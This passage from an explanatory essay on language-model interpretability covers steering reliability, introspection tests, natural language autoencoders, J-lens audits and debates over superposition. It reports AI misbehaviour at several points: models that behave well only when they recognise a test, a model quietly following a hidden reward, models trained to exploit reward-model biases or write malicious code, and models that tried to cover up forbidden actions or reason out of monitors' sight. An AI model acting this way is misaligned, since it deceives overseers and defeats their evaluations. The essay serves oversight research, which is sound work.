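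The 53 per cent compliance on conflicting instructions is also an average of very different cases. Each of the four conflicts had two versions, depending on which demand came from the developer. Six of the eight cases exceeded 65 per cent, while the other two stayed near zero. Steering got Llama to write plain prose in 85 per cent of outputs when the developer asked for it and the user wanted JSON, a data format. It almost never got Llama to write JSON when the two demands were swapped.

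### Five steps in a row

Reasoning toward a goal usually takes several steps, so small failure rates add up. Suppose that each step follows its target 70 per cent of the time, the rate at which J-lens swaps redirected single inferences in Claude Sonnet 4.5. If failures are independent, the chance that five steps in a row succeed is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

The whole chain would work about 17 per cent of the time. Raising that to 90 per cent would require each step to succeed about 98 per cent of the time.

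Real failures may not be independent, because they can cluster in particular tasks, as they did with the JSON instructions. If steering always works on 70 per cent of tasks and never on the rest, five-step chains succeed 70 per cent of the time, but repeating a failed attempt doesn't help.

Each step also changes the text that the next one starts from. In one example from Kortukov and colleagues, the DeepSeek model complied with a request 70 per cent of the time when its reasoning began with "Okay, so I need to", but 40 per cent of the time when it began with "Alright, so I need to". If one successful step makes the next more likely to succeed, the chain does better than the simple calculation suggests. A five-step chain with a 70 per cent success rate for the first step and 90 per cent for each later one succeeds 46 per cent of the time. If repeated steering damages the text, later steps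 may succeed less often. With rates of 70, 60, 50, 40 and 30 per cent, the whole chain would succeed less than 3 per cent of the time.

Even if each step in a five-step chain succeeds 70 per cent of the time overall, the whole chain could succeed anywhere from 0 to 70 per cent of the time. It could never succeed because the steps would produce an average of 1.5 failures per chain, enough for every chain to contain at least one.

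## How to check what a concept representation means and what it leaves out

Suppose a company's engineers find a direction they label "refund the customer", and steering along it makes an agent issue more refunds. Before relying on it as a target, they need to check whether the label is right, since the direction might track any talk of money. They also need to check whether the agent normally uses this representation to decide on refunds, because steering can cause refunds even if the agent usually decides another way. Finally, they need to check what their reading of the representation misses. For example, the agent might combine the concept with a condition it represents elsewhere, such as "if the customer threatens to complain".

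Each of these needs its own evidence. For example, people rated the names of Steerling's concepts by comparing them with training text, which gave no evidence about how the model uses the concepts.

### Asking the model

The cheapest check is to ask the model what it is thinking about. But language models learn from text full of people describing their thoughts, so they can give a convincing answer that has no connection to their activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a report to count as introspection:

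- The report is accurate.
- It depends on the state it describes. A model that calls itself a transformer is right, but it learned to say so in training and would say it whatever its activations were.
- The connection is internal. A model steered to obsess about bridges might notice after a few sentences, but only by reading its own text, as anyone else could.
- The model registers the state before putting it into words. If a model has written "I am thinking about" and steering then makes it write "love", the sentence is true, but the model recognised nothing beforehand.

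Lindsey tested Claude models by concept injection, which means steering a model with a known concept and asking whether it notices anything. In one trial, Lindsey subtracted the activations for an ordinary prompt from those for a prompt in capital letters, and added the difference to Claude Opus 4.1's activations while it was answering. Before writing anything that could have revealed the concept, the model reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. In a control trial without an injection, it reported nothing unusual.

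Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time when Lindsey used the right layer and strength. Other models did so less often. A bare "yes" would mean little if a model also said yes in a fifth of control trials, but naming the right concept is much harder to do by luck. A "no" is weak evidence even if the model never raises a false alarm. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a concept is present and the model detects it 20 per cent of the time, then after a "no" the chance is still

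0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.44

A model may name the injected concept correctly but invent the rest of its report. For example, Opus 4.1 described the injected thought as "overly intense", and Lindsey had no way to verify that.

An edit can also change a model's reports about its intentions. Lindsey put the out-of-place word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply, and the model later called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. So if a developer sets a target and then asks the model whether it meant to pursue that target, the edit itself could cause the model to answer yes.

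### What a model can report

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines which part of a concept's representation a model uses when it reports what it is thinking of. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as sports, and then name it. When they swapped the J-lens direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model said it had been thinking of rugby.

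They then built a fuller representation of each concept by recording activations just before the model answered "Tell me about rugby" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space part, made of at most 16 J-lens directions, accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of this vector's variance. They rescaled all the edits to the same size and counted how often the new item reached the model's five most likely answers:

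| What they swapped | New item in the top five |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions for the two words | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space strengths held fixed | 0% |

J-lens directions have an advantage in such comparisons, but a gap of 59 to 5 per cent is large. A model could therefore represent a concept strongly in the other 93 per cent and be unable to name it.

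A model can use a concept that, like the widths of lines, enters the J-space only when someone asks about it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage that called for an adjective next. When they asked for the next word, the model chose "unacceptable", but "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When they asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage.

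Asking a model about a concept can create the representation the question was meant to check. Even telling a model to ignore a concept made the concept more active than not mentioning it. Interviewing a refund agent tests what the agent represents during the interview, which may differ from what it represents while handling a refund.

### Describing activations in sentences

Reading activations from outside avoids having to question the model. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary sentences (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of a few paragraphs. The reconstructor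 receives only this description and produces ĥ, an approximation of h.

Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a good reconstruction, and trains the reconstructor to make better use of them. The researchers score the result as

fraction explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 10 from h̄ and the reconstructions miss by 3, the score is 0.7. The two copies started at 0.3 to 0.4, after learning from summaries of text, and finished between 0.6 and 0.8. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the descriptions also became more informative as the reconstructions improved.

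Reconstruction penalizes the verbalizer for leaving out something that shapes much of the activation. But the two copies could still develop a private code, in which the words don't mean what a reader takes them to mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

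A description can score well and still leave out something important. The J-space never accounted for more than about 10 per cent of the variance in Claude's activations, while these reconstructions miss 20 to 40 per cent, so a description could in principle score 0.8 and omit everything in the J-space. The tool also reads only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model.

### Invented details

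Descriptions often contain false statements about the model's input text, and training did not make these rarer. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. One likely reason is that a wrong detail can still help the reconstructor. The name of a Korean chronicle indicates the right kind of activation, even if the passage is about other records.

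Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting one statement at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true statement worsened it more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related statement worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. The pattern was too noisy to show whether any particular statement was true. Two rules of thumb helped somewhat. Statements were more often true if they were about broad themes rather than specific details, and if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once.

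Researchers can check a claim about a passage by reading the passage, but they have no comparable way to check a claim about what the model is thinking. In a test where Claude Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer, it declined without mentioning any suspicion, while a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To find out whether such descriptions are informative, the researchers varied how much each situation resembled a test. Mentions of being tested appeared more often in descriptions from evaluations than in those from real use, and less often when the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. Of 50 transcripts of staff using Claude for programming, the method flagged only two, both conversations about designing evaluations.

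This supports the label for evaluation awareness in general, but it can't confirm a statement about a particular moment, which is what an engineer would want after an agent has done something strange.

### Editing the description

A description can also be tested by changing it. Opus 4.6 continued the couplet about the carrot with a starving rabbit, and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor. If Δ is the difference between the two results, the edit to the model's activation at the line break was

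h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

With a large enough α, the edit worked about half the time, and the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Other lines made less sense, including one about a mouse in a cat's house. The plan may depend on other layers or tokens, or the reconstructor may have captured only part of the plan.

The word "mouse" was in the edited description, so the edit might just have made the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the prompt also contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of one token in that line and applied the resulting edit at that token. Odd answers were more common than after a random edit, and every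 answer was still a number.

The edit did not name any odd number. The model apparently chose one using its belief about what would be rewarded, much as it used "ant" to work out the number of legs. Of the two experiments, this one is better evidence that a description identified something the model reasons from.

Evidence from outside the model, such as its training data, can also confirm an interpretation. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers guessed that the training data contained questions translated into English with the answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

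### Looking for hidden aims with the J-lens

Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to audit two models trained to misbehave. In one, which exploited biases in the reward models that had graded it, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". In the other, which tended to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". Gurnee and colleagues did not need to train a detector on examples of the bad behaviour to get these readings.

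The logit lens also finds much of this kind of content, though less reliably. Running both methods takes little extra effort and can catch mistakes, but their agreement is not fully independent evidence because both use the same output matrix to turn activations into words.

A single word doesn't show who is doing what. "Trick" could mean that the model intends to trick someone, or that it has noticed someone else's trick. On another prompt, the lens showed Claude recognising that search results contained an attempt to manipulate it, so words about deception can appear in an honest model. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, whereas an auditor of an unfamiliar model would have to pick out "reward" from thousands of harmless readings without already knowing that it mattered.

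Natural language autoencoders have passed a test closer to that situation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model with a misaligned aim. Agents that could read the model's activations with these autoencoders found the cause more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without seeing the data that had produced the aim.

The best check on a suspicious reading is to remove the concept and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In some evaluations of Claude, the J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing them could bring out malicious behaviour that was otherwise hidden. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because it often recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted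 a direction for evaluation awareness, it misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time.

When the J-lens does not show a concept, the lens may have missed it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in the J-lens's average contribute very noisy values. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate matrix for each, and gives little weight to clusters that produce poor readings. It also filters out spurious tokens. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens did, so some concepts that seemed absent from J-lens readings may have been present in the model.

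### Do networks have clean units?

These methods would matter less if a network's own parts had clear meanings. An engineer could then find the neuron for refunds, see what it connects to and set it directly. Researchers gave up on this approach partly because neurons seemed to mix unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation is superposition. A network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts. The mixtures are largely arbitrary, because many ways of assigning concepts to neurons work about equally well. On this view, researchers need a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts before they can study them.

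Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish that view, rejected it in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the early evidence, with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. Researchers had understood almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer, but in the retrained model 99 to 100 per cent of them were easy to interpret. The model's size and training data hadn't changed, so a shortage of neurons can't have been the main reason the original neurons were hard to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons stood for broader concepts, such as cars in general, instead of mixing unrelated ones.

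For language models the evidence is more preliminary. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure. With newer tools and a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent have one main function, 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. This count treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron separately. Many neurons that seem to mix functions turn out to have developed from one idea. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

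Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on what counts as related and on how weak an activation one includes. Knowing the neuron's history makes "iy" and "do it yourself" look like one job, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might call them two. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A fairer test of the two views would be to predict, from a neuron's early training, which jobs it will later acquire, since those predictions should fail if the packing is arbitrary.

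The *Titanic* neuron also shows how a tool can give a wrong label. The tool examined only the text before each activation, so some activations looked unrelated to the ship until researchers noticed that the next word was often "boat". This resembles the difference between features that respond to what a model has read and features that affect what it writes.

Supporters of the superposition view also see a problem in the connections between units. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) argue in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even perfectly clean features would have to interact through a residual stream with too few dimensions to keep them apart. Some pairs of features would then have strong connections that do nothing useful. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such connections went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. An engineer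 who saw a strong connection from "refund" to "apology" might conclude that the first causes the second, even if the model never uses the connection.

Cammarata's evidence is strongest on InceptionV1. It is a good reason to try a network's own neurons before training a second model to replace them, but it is still necessary to test how the network uses those neurons. Also, many of the concept directions in language model experiments are in the residual stream, where several neurons can write a concept together, so the concept may not match any one of them.

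### Why two leading teams narrowed their aims

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now works on specific safety problems and measures progress with proxy tasks, which are tests meant to show whether a method helps with the real problem.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders in 2024 was a large part of the reason. Nanda and colleagues had judged them by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a few features, and better designs kept reducing the error. But nobody knew what a smaller error meant, or how small it had to be before people could rely on the features. Proxy tasks gave clearer results. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and it mostly didn't. Scores for natural language autoencoders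 are similarly hard to interpret, since it isn't obvious what an engineer can conclude from a score of 0.8 but not from 0.6.

Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly aimed to break networks into interpretable components and describe how they interact. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems this way much better than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Another reason is that models have carried out real cyber exploits and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were representing at the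 time.

Neither team has shown that complete decomposition is impossible, and Nanda and colleagues say that more time and investment might achieve it. A commenter on their post objected that people who make important discoveries can seldom say in advance what those discoveries will be useful for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises the new approach because researchers who judge tools only by results may stop asking whether the tools give any understanding. Its example is the natural language autoencoder, whose users can't trace which part of an activation led to a given statement.

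That criticism applies to concept targets. A proxy task can show that an edit works on the tested cases, but engineers who don't know why it works have little reason to expect it to work elsewhere. But they never had a full account of the network anyway, and using a well-chosen test is much better than trusting a label.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and adding more complex ones only when those fail. For the refund agent, engineers could first write cases where "refund the customer" and "mention money" call for different actions, and check which of the two the direction follows. They could then remove the direction during ordinary work, without steering, to see whether decisions about refunds change. If the agent still issues the same refunds, it can make the decision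 without that direction, and setting the direction will not give them control over it.

Finding a hidden condition is harder. The engineers can vary conditions such as whether a customer threatens to complain, whether a manager is watching and how large the refund is, but only if they think of them. A complete decomposition would have listed the conditions. Without one, they can use a J-lens or a natural language autoencoder to search the agent's activations for unexpected concepts, and treat whatever they find as a suggestion for what to test next.
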